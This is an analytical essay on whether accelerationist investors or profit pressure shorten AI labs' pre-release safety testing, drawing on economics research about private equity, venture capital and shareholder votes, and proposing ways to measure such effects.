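Private equity ownership affected patient safety in nursing homes. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) used the records of 4.2 million short-stay patients at American nursing homes between 2000 and 2017. Private equity firms bought 1,674 of the homes in 128 deals. A simple comparison suggested that the purchases raised patients' chance of dying during the stay or in the following 90 days by only about 2%.

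But the homes had also started to take healthier patients, who are less likely to die under any owner. To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues used the fact that people tend to choose a home near where they live. Suppose two equally ill patients live in the same city, one near a home owned by a private equity firm and the other near a home with a different kind of owner. Distance affects which home each patient chooses, but it has no obvious connection with how ill they are. Using this method, the study found that going to a private equity home raised the death rate by 11%.

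So selection can hide an owner's effect as well as create a false one. If investors picked AI labs that already differed in the direction opposite to the investors' influence, a comparison of labs could find no effect even though there was one.

After the buyouts, nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, spent 3% fewer hours per patient. The homes employed more registered nurses, who look after the sickest patients, and the quality of those patients' care does not seem to have fallen. Most of the extra deaths were among lower-risk patients.

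Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found that workplaces became safer after private equity buyouts. They followed 13,452 workplaces belonging to 244 listed companies bought between 1997 and 2007. Injuries per employee fell by 11.1% to 15.0% compared with similar workplaces in the same industries. The improvement began in the second year and lasted at least until the fourth. Government inspectors also found fewer violations on unannounced visits, which suggests that the fall in injuries wasn't only due to underreporting.

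The executives Cohn and colleagues interviewed described closer monitoring and more attention to routine operations. A former executive at one private equity firm said earnings were sometimes "explicitly projected to go down for the first two years" because the new owners were investing in later growth. The executive thought a listed company couldn't do this.

Some of the data fit that account. Injuries fell more at companies that many analysts had followed and whose shareholders had traded in and out quickly. Injuries did not detectably change after buyouts of companies that were already private, though that sample was small. Cohn and colleagues call the explanation speculative, which is fair because companies with many analysts are also bigger.

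*Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021) found a similar pattern in coal mines. Safety became much worse when listed companies owned the mines, mainly in those where productivity rose most. The paper attributes this partly to shareholders knowing less than managers, and partly to private owners' ties to local communities. Anthropic's new shareholders can similarly see its revenue every quarter but can't easily see how thoroughly it tests a model.

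### Why owners seeking returns had opposite effects

The most convincing explanation for the difference between the nursing homes and the factories is that different parties paid for the harm. Both had the same type of owner, so the owner's desire for profit can't explain it.

When a factory worker is injured, the company loses the worker's time, may have to pay compensation or a fine, and may see other workers quit or ask for higher wages. An owner who studies the accounts carefully enough will notice these costs. Companies owned by private equity firms were also more likely to reach an IPO, usually the most profitable way for the firm to sell, if their injuries had fallen more.

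A nursing home owner loses much less money by neglecting a patient. The government provides about 75% of the average home's revenue, and published quality ratings have little or no effect on which homes people choose. Many patients are too ill to compare homes or move. Gupta and colleagues found that the decline in quality came from homes that relied more heavily on Medicare, the government insurance programme for older people. They cite Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta, who found that private equity owners increased nurse staffing where homes had to compete for patients and reduced it elsewhere.

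Caskey and Ozel's results fit this explanation too. The link between earnings pressure and injuries was weaker in states where compensation was expensive, in industries with strong unions, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk.

Debt probably also matters. Interest payments at the nursing homes more than tripled after the buyouts, and quality fell most at the homes with the largest financial liabilities. In the factories, injuries fell less when the buyout involved more debt, although that estimate was imprecise.

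An AI lab faces both kinds of harm. When its model fails a paying customer, the lab is in the factory owner's position, but the victims of a catastrophe would have even less influence over it than patients have over a nursing home. Investors who want returns might therefore lead a lab to make its products more reliable but shorten its tests for catastrophic risks. A single "safety" score that combined the two could show no change.

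### Do investors change companies or just choose them?

Venture capitalists certainly choose. Whether they also change the companies they choose is harder to establish.

Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, in *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, tested this using new airline routes that shortened the journey between a company and an investor who already owned part of it. Among 22,986 American companies with venture funding between 1977 and 2006, they found 1,131 such cases, with an average saving of about two hours on the round trip. The investor had chosen the company before the route opened, so selection couldn't explain what happened afterwards.

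After the new route opened, the companies produced 3.1% more patents, and other inventors cited each patent 5.8% more often. The probability of an IPO rose by 1.0%. The effect remained when Bernstein and colleagues compared companies with others in the same city and year to account for local booms that could have brought both new flights and new patents. In a separate survey of 306 venture capitalists, almost 90% agreed that a direct flight would lead them to visit a company more often.

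These effects are small, but two hours less travel makes an investor only slightly more involved. The difference between an active investor and none at all is presumably much larger.

The effect came mainly from lead investors, whom Bernstein and colleagues define as those who have backed the company longest. Other investors made little difference. If AI labs are similar, a lab's full list of shareholders is a poor measure of influence. Andreessen Horowitz would matter most at labs where it led a funding round, such as Thinking Machines Lab.

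But founders also want patents and IPOs, so an investor who helps a founder get them meets little resistance. The study didn't measure safety, and it contains no case where the investor wanted less safety than the founder did.

### Funds that invest according to their beliefs

The closest thing to a test of investor ideology comes from research on socially responsible funds, whose beliefs favour caution. These funds promise to consider the environment and the treatment of workers as well as returns. In *Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior?*, Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues (2021) noted that all the funds in their sample claimed to choose well-behaved companies, and 81% also claimed to press companies to improve.

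The funds kept their first promise. Heath and colleagues used 18 measures, including pollution, injuries, employees' reviews of their employer, and the diversity of the board. Companies in which these funds held more shares polluted much less for each dollar of sales. A one-standard-deviation increase in the funds' ownership went with emissions about half as high. (The estimate is 65 log points, which works out at 48% lower.)

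To find out whether the funds caused any of this, Heath and colleagues used fund ratings from the research company Morningstar. The ratings depend on past returns and have sharp cut-offs, so two funds with almost identical records can get three and four stars, and investors put more money into the one with four. Heath and colleagues matched socially responsible funds that had just gained the extra star with ordinary funds that had just missed it. The socially responsible funds ended up 22.9% larger as a result, and used much of the new money to buy more of the shares they already held.

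After the extra money came in, the companies held by the socially responsible funds didn't improve on any of the 18 measures, even two or three years later. Funds that claimed to press companies had no more effect than funds that made no such claim. The extra money also didn't lead to more shareholder proposals on these subjects. On this evidence, socially responsible funds hold well-behaved companies only because they choose them.

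This result is weak evidence that investors' beliefs don't change companies, because these funds together owned an average of only 0.27% of each company. If every fund had grown by 22.9%, their combined share would have risen to about 0.33%, an increase a chief executive could easily fail to notice. The result is therefore a poor guide to the influence of a venture firm that leads a funding round and puts a partner on the board.

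An accelerationist investor's request for an earlier release should be easier to grant than a socially responsible fund's request, because other shareholders often want an earlier release too. Socially responsible funds ask companies to spend money on something other shareholders may not care about.

Fund managers also had little reason to try to improve companies. Their customers choose funds by their holdings, so a manager gains more by owning a clean company than by spending years cleaning up a dirty one. Heath and colleagues found that the funds didn't even favour companies that had recently improved. A venture capitalist who writes a manifesto about technology may care more about whether a company changes.

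### Political beliefs in venture capital

Newer studies measure venture capitalists' beliefs through their political donations. *Partisan Bias in Venture Capital Financing* (Wu, Symitsi and Bozos, 2024) matched donation records with 37,717 investments in 9,138 American companies between 2000 and 2021. It compared each investment with similar companies that the same venture firm could have funded that year but didn't. A deal was about 13% more likely when the investor and the chief executive had more similar politics.

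Companies whose chief executives agreed more closely with their investors politically were less likely to go public or be acquired, and those that did took longer. Wintoki and Xi (2020) found a similar bias among mutual fund managers, who put more money into companies run by people from their own party but earned no extra return.

Professional investors let their beliefs influence where they put other people's money, and this can lower their returns, though they probably don't intend it to. Wu and colleagues think that people who agree with each other become overconfident and stop noticing problems. An accelerationist investor and an impatient founder might likewise talk each other out of a test that both would have wanted if either had been more sceptical.

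Wu and colleagues also have some evidence of what happens after the investment. When a change of partners moved a venture firm's politics closer to those of a chief executive it had already backed, a successful exit became less likely. The firm hadn't chosen the company for its politics in these cases, so the political similarity itself seems to have reduced the chance of success, although the new partners may also have differed from the old ones in skill.

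*Political Polarization and Venture Capital Investment*, which uses American data from 1990 to 2021, reports that investors who prefer politically similar partners bring in fewer co-investors and divide their money into fewer rounds. With fewer co-investors, a company has fewer people who might object to a bad plan.

Founders choose like-minded people too. *Political Polarization, Nonpartisans, and Entrepreneurial Team Performance* (De Figueiredo, Silverman and colleagues, 2026) linked more than 10,000 founders of Californian startups to their voter registrations and found that venture-backed teams became more politically uniform between 2007 and 2019. Such agreement isn't always harmful, since startups whose founders had mixed politics were more likely to shut down, according to *Political alignment in entrepreneurial teams*.

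None of these studies looked at product safety, and political party is a crude guide to someone's views on AI. The studies make it more plausible that accelerationists and impatient founders seek each other out, but they don't show that either then changes the other's mind about a release date.

### How much the person in charge matters

If founders choose investors who agree with them, we need to know how much a company's behaviour depends on its leader. *Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) followed about 500 top executives who had each worked for at least three years at two or more large American companies. If an executive cut dividends at one company and then at the next, the habit was probably the executive's and not either company's.

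They first built statistical models of companies' decisions, using each company's circumstances and permanent characteristics. Adding the executives' identities increased the share of variation the models explained by more than four percentage points on average, after a correction for the extra variables. Executives mattered most for acquisitions, diversification, dividends, interest payments and cost-cutting.

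Bertrand and Schoar point out two possible explanations for a company changing under a new executive. The executive may impose a personal style on a company whose board is too weak to object, or the board may already want to expand and hire someone known for expanding. The statistics look the same in both cases, but the executive causes the change only in the first.

The finding is also disputed. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, tried to replicate it and questioned whether the method shows personal style at all. But Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020), in *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, followed executives between companies and found that they affected how strongly a company's shares moved with the market. Executives who had started their careers in a recession differed from the rest, which is easier to explain if experience shapes how people run companies.

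Politics seems to be part of this. Hutton and others, cited by Wu and colleagues, found in 2014 that companies with Republican managers borrowed less and spent less on research. Wu and colleagues also cite conflicting studies of political agreement between chief executives and directors. One found that it reduced a company's value, and another that it made a sudden collapse in the share price less likely. So even if we knew that Marc Andreessen and Mark Zuckerberg shared the same politics, we couldn't say whether Meta was worse run as a result.

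A leader's habits probably matter more at an AI lab than at the companies Bertrand and Schoar studied. Many of the executives in that study were finance chiefs or division heads who answered to a chief executive and a board, whereas several labs have founders whom nobody can outvote. *Managerial Style and Attention*, by Dessein and Santos, gives another reason. In its theory, managers give more of their limited attention to what they already understand, so in a complicated business small differences in expertise can lead to very different companies.

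The method doesn't work well for founders. Ilya Sutskever, Mira Murati and Dario Amodei all left OpenAI and started their own labs, so those labs have no earlier period under someone else to compare with.

### How far this carries over to AI labs

The findings on return pressure apply to AI labs better than the findings on belief do. Anthropic's computing commitments resemble debt, and it now has shareholders who will soon compare its earnings with forecasts. Nothing about AI makes managers immune to the temptations that Caskey and Ozel found in other industries. But both leading labs slowed down this autumn while they were concerned about money, so managers can evidently resist those temptations.

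The findings on investors' influence may not apply to the largest AI labs. A typical startup depends on a few venture capitalists who know its managers well, but the largest labs raise tens of billions of dollars from dozens of investors. A firm that owns a fraction of one percent of OpenAI may have no more influence over it than a socially responsible fund has over an oil company. Bernstein and colleagues' results are more relevant to young labs such as Mistral and Thinking Machines Lab. They may also apply to OpenAI in 2022, when it depended heavily on Microsoft.

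Researchers would struggle to detect effects of this size at AI labs. Caskey and Ozel found a 12% difference in injuries using data from 868 companies. If an accelerationist investor shortened a three-week test by the same proportion, the lab would release its model two and a half days earlier. But there are fewer than a dozen leading labs, and their release dates vary by weeks for other reasons.

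Safety outcomes are also harder to measure at AI labs. AI labs don't publish what they spend on safety, and companies in other industries generally don't track it, so Cohn and Wardlaw counted injuries instead. This works because injuries are common. The average workplace in their sample had about four a year for every hundred employees, and a company that neglected its machines would soon have more. But an AI lab could cut short its tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons for years without anything going wrong, and its record would look the same as if it had tested properly.

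## Tests that could separate belief from profit

Cutting tests short usually doesn't cause an accident, so researchers would have to study the release decision itself. They would need to know what each investor believed, what the lab did, and what it would probably have done under a different owner.

### What investors believed before they invested

Researchers should judge an investor's beliefs only by evidence from before the investment. Someone who already owns part of a lab gains by praising whatever the lab does, so later statements may reflect that financial interest rather than belief.

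Andreessen published his manifesto in October 2023, but his firm had reportedly bought OpenAI shares that April. The manifesto can therefore count as evidence of belief that predates the firm's investments in Mistral, xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, but not its purchase of OpenAI shares.

Political donations are harder to fake than essays because they cost money, and US campaigns must name anyone who gives them more than $200. But an investor with AI shares may oppose regulation just to protect the value of those shares. This motive is harder to rule out when the donation comes after the investment. Leading the Future, a political committee that campaigns against strict AI laws, started in August 2025 with backing from Andreessen Horowitz, after the firm had invested in all five labs.

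A survey could measure how much money an investor would give up for speed, which essays and gifts don't show. Researchers could ask investors whether they would still want a lab to release now if it expected a four-week wait to add $50 million to the value of their stake. Varying the amount would show the point at which each investor changes their mind. Someone who switches at $80 million values speed at $20 million a week, which is roughly what L stands for in the release model. Investors would risk no money by answering, and a venture capitalist who wants to attract impatient founders might exaggerate, but the answers would still come closer to measuring this tradeoff than any evidence now public.

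### A scale built from votes

Shareholder votes also record what investors want, and economists already have a method for using them to place investors on a scale. *Investor Ideology* (Bolton, Li and colleagues, 2019) did this for 262 investors, mostly mutual fund companies and public pension funds, using votes on 15,035 proposals at American listed companies in the year to June 2012.

Their method, W-NOMINATE, comes from research on Congress. It starts by counting how often each pair of voters agrees. For example, the Californian pension fund CalPERS and the fund managers Fidelity and GAMCO all voted on the same 6,359 proposals. Fidelity agreed with GAMCO on 91.8% of them and with CalPERS on 89.1%, while CalPERS and GAMCO agreed on only 86.3%, so Fidelity belongs between the other two.

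The method then gives each voter a position between −1 and +1. Each proposal gets two positions, one for the outcome if it passes and one if it fails. Voters usually choose the outcome nearer to them, with some randomness, and a voter exactly halfway between the two is equally likely to choose either. A computer adjusts all the positions to make the votes actually cast as probable as possible.

Funds that advertise social responsibility, such as Domini and Calvert, were at one end of the first dimension, and funds that opposed proposals likely to cost shareholders money were at the other. A second dimension separated funds friendly to management from those that tried to discipline it.

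The scale correctly classified more than 88% of votes, but guessing "in favour" every time would have been right about 84% of the time. The one-dimensional version made between a quarter and a third fewer errors than guessing that everyone votes with the majority.

Bolton and colleagues say that the method can't explain where a voter's ideology comes from. Fifty-one funds had almost the same position as ISS, a firm that advises investors on how to vote. They may have agreed with ISS or copied its advice to save time. Some funds may also vote to impress their own clients.

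Accelerationism is harder to detect from shareholder votes. If a proposal asked a company to spend more on AI safety, an accelerationist and an investor who thinks the spending is a waste of money would probably both vote against it, and both would be placed at the money-conscious end of the scale. Separating them would require a proposal to develop AI faster at shareholders' expense, and there is no sign that anyone has submitted one. Federal rules also let companies exclude proposals about ordinary business, which probably includes the release date of a particular model.

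### Votes on AI at the big technology companies

Shareholders have voted on AI many times, though. In December 2023 a proposal at Microsoft about AI and misinformation won 21% of the vote, according to Fortune (2024). Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) found that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026.

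The proposals also changed, so this doesn't show that shareholders became more accelerationist. The most popular proposal in 2026, a request for Amazon to explain how data centres would affect its climate targets, got 18.4% of the vote. Another Amazon proposal, for an advisory council on AI that would represent workers, got 0.001%. Neither result is much evidence of how long shareholders want models to be tested.

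Founders' votes also distort the totals. At Meta, 10.2% of votes supported a proposal about the risks of using outside data to train AI. The founder controls 60.8% of the votes, so if he voted against it, support among everyone else was about 26% (10.2 ÷ 39.2). *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates that support for giving every share one vote would rise from 31% to 96% without the shares that carry ten votes each.

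Meta's shareholders also vote on Andreessen himself, and he received 95.9% of the vote at the 2026 meeting, according to *Meta AGM Results*. If Zuckerberg voted for Andreessen, roughly 90% of the other votes also went to Andreessen. Some of those shareholders may like his views on AI, but two less famous directors, Peggy Alford and John Elkann, received only 86.4% and 82.7%, so shareholders evidently considered factors other than directors' views on AI.

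Researchers who compare ballots over time also need to know which proposals never reached a vote. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals on all topics, and four still went to a vote. In 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, stopped reviewing companies' requests to exclude proposals. Amazon tried to exclude seven that year, and none went to a vote.

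The investors who matter most here are mostly missing from these records. Mutual funds must publish their votes, but venture firms invest mainly in private companies, whose shareholder votes nobody publishes. Fidelity is an exception because its funds vote at Alphabet and Meta and have bought shares in Anthropic and xAI. The votes could help place Fidelity on a scale, but they couldn't help place a venture firm like Andreessen Horowitz.

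### Dates and amounts inside the lab

To measure haste, researchers need to count the days between finishing a model and releasing it. The count is more accurate if it starts on the day the lab first had a version it might have released, because starting when training last stopped can make a careful lab look hasty. Suppose testers find a fault five weeks after that first version, the lab spends a week retraining the model, and it releases the new version a week later. The lab waited seven weeks counting from the first version, but only one counting from the end of retraining.

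A study of release timing should include cancelled models. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra has no release date, but leaving it out would make OpenAI look hastier than it was. Medical researchers have standard methods for the same problem, which arises when patients are still alive at the end of a study. The lab's originally planned release date would also be useful, because if an investor speeds up a release, it should come before that date.

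Researchers who measure testing time should record staff hours and computing power separately, since a lab that automates its tests will need fewer people. They should also separate tests for catastrophic risks from tests of whether the product works.

Safety spending, whether on staff or computing power, is meaningful only as a share of the lab's total. A lab that doubles its safety staff from 50 to 100 while growing from 1,000 employees to 4,000 has cut safety's share of staff from 5% to 2.5%.

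Labs have nearly all of this information but publish almost none of it. They could give it to a university under a confidentiality agreement, as companies sometimes do with other sensitive records. But the labs that agreed would probably be the ones with the least to hide.

### Before and after an investor arrives

The obvious test with these records is to compare a lab before and after an accelerationist invests, using similar labs to estimate how much would have changed anyway. Suppose the lab's average delay falls from 8 weeks to 5, while the average at similar labs falls from 7 weeks to 5.5. The investor's estimated effect is the 3-week drop minus the 1.5-week drop at the other labs, or a reduction of 1.5 weeks.

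That estimate depends on which labs are used for comparison. An investor brings money as well as beliefs, so the comparison labs should have raised similar amounts at about the same time from investors with no known views on AI. Even then, the estimate could still be wrong, because the founder may have chosen an accelerationist investor because the lab was about to speed up, and the comparison labs may have sped up to keep pace with it.

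Few cases are suitable. Andreessen Horowitz led the first funding round at Thinking Machines Lab, so there is no earlier period to study. Mistral had released very little before Andreessen Horowitz invested. OpenAI had a longer history, but the firm bought its shares a few months after ChatGPT launched, when almost everything about the company was changing.

### Investors in the same round

Another test is to compare accelerationist investors with non-accelerationists who put the same amount into the same lab at the same time. They all bought at the same price, so they would gain equally from a rise in the lab's value.

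Anthropic's funding round of May 2026 might suit such a test. The Edge Singapore carried a report that several firms each planned to invest about $2 billion, and that Founders Fund and General Catalyst also planned to take part. The terms could still change, so researchers would need the final amounts. They would also have to decide whether Founders Fund counts as accelerationist.

Because all these investors share one lab with one release date, comparing them can't show whose wishes affected that date, which would need separate evidence. If researchers could see the investors' messages to management, the comparison could show whether accelerationists ask for different things. Finding that they ask for earlier releases than other investors do, when waiting would be profitable, would be initial evidence that belief influences their requests.

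Two investors with equal stakes in a lab can still have different financial interests. One might also own a competitor, or might have to return money to its own backers within two years and so prefer quick gains.

### The sale of FTX's stake in Anthropic

A change of owner is more informative when something outside the lab forces it, as with the new airline routes in the study by Bernstein and colleagues. Anthropic appears to have had such a change in 2024.

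The cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also backed efforts to reduce the dangers of AI (Fortune, 2025). After FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, its administrators had to sell the shares to repay customers. The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million* and crypto.news' *FTX sells remaining Anthropic shares for $452m* describe the two main stages of the sale.

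| Stage | Shares | Price | Largest named buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 29.5 million | $884 million | ATIC Third International Investment, of Abu Dhabi ($500 million); Jane Street ($100 million); funds managed by Fidelity |
| About two months later | 15 million | $452 million | G Squared ($135 million) |

The sales raised about $1.34 billion. The largest buyer was ATIC, a Gulf investment company, which bought 16.6 million shares, or 37% of the total. None of the buyers in the table is known for arguing that AI development should go faster.

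FTX's shares in Anthropic probably carried no votes. *Sovereign funds circle FTX's $1b stake in Anthropic*, a crypto.news article based partly on CNBC's reporting, described them as non-voting Class B stock. In an earlier online discussion, *If FTX is liquidated who ends up controlling Anthropic*, one participant pointed out that the shares' voting rights depended on documents Anthropic hadn't published.

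The sale was also less random than one might expect in a bankruptcy. The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors* reports that Anthropic's founders could reject buyers and that the company ruled out Saudi money on national security grounds. The administrators could also choose when to sell. Blockworks' *FTX wants to unload $1.4B Anthropic stake* reports that they asked the court to let them sell at "optimal and appropriate" times after Anthropic had raised money of its own.

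The sale probably had little effect on Anthropic's releases, because the new owners had no votes, Anthropic received none of their money, and they had no obvious wish to hurry the company. A finding of no change would therefore be almost no evidence about accelerationists elsewhere. But researchers could still use the sale to check their method. If they estimated that the sale shortened Anthropic's tests by three weeks, the estimate would probably be wrong.

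FTX's bankruptcy in November 2022 is in some ways the more interesting event, because it replaced an investor who worried about AI with administrators who had to raise as much money as possible for creditors, and Anthropic had no say in the date. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, and there is no earlier public model release from Anthropic to compare with later ones.

A better test would be possible if a court made Google sell its stake in Anthropic, which the US Justice Department proposed before dropping the idea in March 2025. The shares would then change hands for reasons unrelated to any model. Under Anthropic's new structure, they would generally gain votes if the buyers were unaffiliated. The new investors still couldn't outvote the founders, so the sale would mainly test whether they could persuade the founders.

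### How many releases a test would need

Even a perfect comparison could fail because there are so few releases. Suppose researchers compare n releases from labs with accelerationist investors and n from other labs. The smallest difference they can reliably detect is about

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ × √(2/n),

where σ is the standard deviation of release delays, a measure of how much they normally vary. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real difference of size δ four times out of five.

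Nobody knows σ, because labs don't publish the dates. If σ is 4 weeks and there are 10 releases in each group, δ is 2.8 × 4 × √0.2, or about 5 weeks. An investor who shortened every test by two weeks would probably go undetected. Even if the two groups had the same average delay, the data would still be compatible with accelerationists making labs about 3.5 weeks faster or slower.

Rearranging the formula gives the number of releases that a smaller difference would require.

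| Difference to detect | Standard deviation of delays | Releases needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | 4 weeks | About 10 |
| 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 63 |
| 0.4 weeks | 2 weeks | 393 |
| 0.4 weeks | 4 weeks | 1,570 |

In the release model's first example, the direct effect of belief is 0.4 weeks. If ten labs each released four major models a year, it would take 78 years to collect enough releases to detect an effect of that size.

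The required sample is larger because releases from the same lab resemble each other. If each lab contributes m releases and the correlation between them is ρ, researchers must multiply the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten releases per lab and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 3.7, so each group would need about 5,800 releases from 580 labs, far more labs than exist.

Researchers could more easily separate belief from profit by studying releases where waiting would make a lab more valuable, because the two conflict most there. In the release model's example of such a case, a committed accelerationist shortened the delay by 2 weeks, an effect that would take 63 releases per group to detect. That is a much more reasonable number, but releases where waiting was clearly profitable are probably a small minority. Better information about each model, such as its size and the faults that testers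 found, would also help by explaining some of the variation in delays.

### What documents could show

We might therefore learn more from the minutes of one board meeting than from every release so far. The minutes could record who asked for an earlier date, what reason they gave, how much the lab's staff expected it to earn by waiting, and what the board decided. With statistics, we would have to infer all this from the release date alone. But a document covers only one decision, so it could show that belief mattered once but not how often it does.

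Investor agreements can show whether an investor has formal power, such as a right to approve the safety budget or receive release plans in advance. A release deadline would be evidence of ideology only if the investor accepted a lower return to get it, or insisted on it after the lab explained that waiting would earn more.

Side letters are private agreements that give one investor rights the others don't have. Researchers should compare an accelerationist's letter with those of other investors in the same round, since a demand that appears in every letter probably came from a lawyer's template.

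The most useful entries in board minutes would be those that record a disagreement. But minutes are usually short and cautiously worded, and lawyers edit them with future lawsuits in mind. Management's slides to the board may be more informative, particularly any revenue forecasts for different release dates.

Memos and messages can reveal influence that doesn't appear in contracts or shareholder registers. In a memo to staff that leaked in 2025, Amodei said he wanted investments from Gulf states to be "purely financial", but admitted that the hope of more money in later rounds could give such investors "some soft power", as TechRepublic's *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* reported. The memo doesn't prove that anyone used this power, but it shows that a chief executive who had thought about the problem considered it real.

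Courts can force companies to hand over such messages, as happened in the Musk trial. A lawsuit over harm caused by a model would be even more useful, because lawyers would ask why the lab released it when it did. Delaware law also lets shareholders inspect a company's records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible misconduct. Since a change in 2025, this has mostly meant formal records like board minutes, not emails. Academic curiosity isn't a proper purpose, so researchers would probably have to wait for someone else's dispute.

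### What US companies must already disclose

Public filings show more about who owns a company than about how it makes decisions. A company that lists its shares must publish its important contracts, but it can redact some commercial terms. Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a class of voting shares must disclose the stake and, if they intend to influence control of the company, describe their plans. This rule probably doesn't cover Amazon's and Google's non-voting stock in Anthropic. Private labs disclose much less. The short form they file after raising money gives the amount but not the investors' names.

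Filings can also be a poor guide to what a company will do. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus as saying the company would not slow down on its own. A month later, Anthropic delayed its next training run.

State laws cover safety and hardly touch on investors. California's SB 53 requires a report for each new frontier model with its release date, a summary of the lab's assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent of outside involvement. Large developers must also publish their safety policies and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, has similar aims. Neither law requires a lab to publish when it finished a model, how many hours it spent on testing or what its shareholders requested.

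A small change to such a law could add the date a lab first considered a model ready to release, which is the most important number researchers lack. SB 53 also protects some employees who report serious dangers. One of them might reveal that an investor had pushed for a risky release, though the law wasn't written with investors in mind.

### Findings that would settle the question

Researchers should decide in advance which investors count as accelerationist and which results would change the researchers' minds. Otherwise they could explain almost any result afterwards, as the comparison of Andreessen Horowitz's investments showed.

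The strongest evidence of an ideological effect would be a case where an accelerationist investor with no outside interest accepted that waiting would be profitable but still pressed for release, other investors preferred to wait, and the lab then changed its plan. An investor's refusal to give a lab more money because of a profitable delay would also be good evidence of belief, but it would show a treatment effect only if the lab responded.

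Over a longer period, a lab might start waiting longer to release models after an accelerationist investor left for an unrelated reason, such as illness or the closing of a fund. This would be stronger evidence that the investor's beliefs had influenced releases if the lab's finances and founders stayed the same, and if the change appeared mainly in releases where waiting was more profitable.

Private records might instead show that accelerationists and ordinary investors made the same requests even when waiting was profitable, with accelerationist directors voting for delay. That would suggest that their beliefs don't affect what they ask for. If accelerationist directors pressed for speed but the founders ignored them, that would suggest that the lab doesn't act on their requests. Either result would count heavily against an ideological effect if it recurred at labs such as Mistral, where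 accelerationists have had the most access.

A statistical result could also count against it, but only if the estimate was precise. An estimate of zero, give or take two days, would rule out any effect large enough to worry about in most releases, while a margin of 3.5 weeks would leave the question open.
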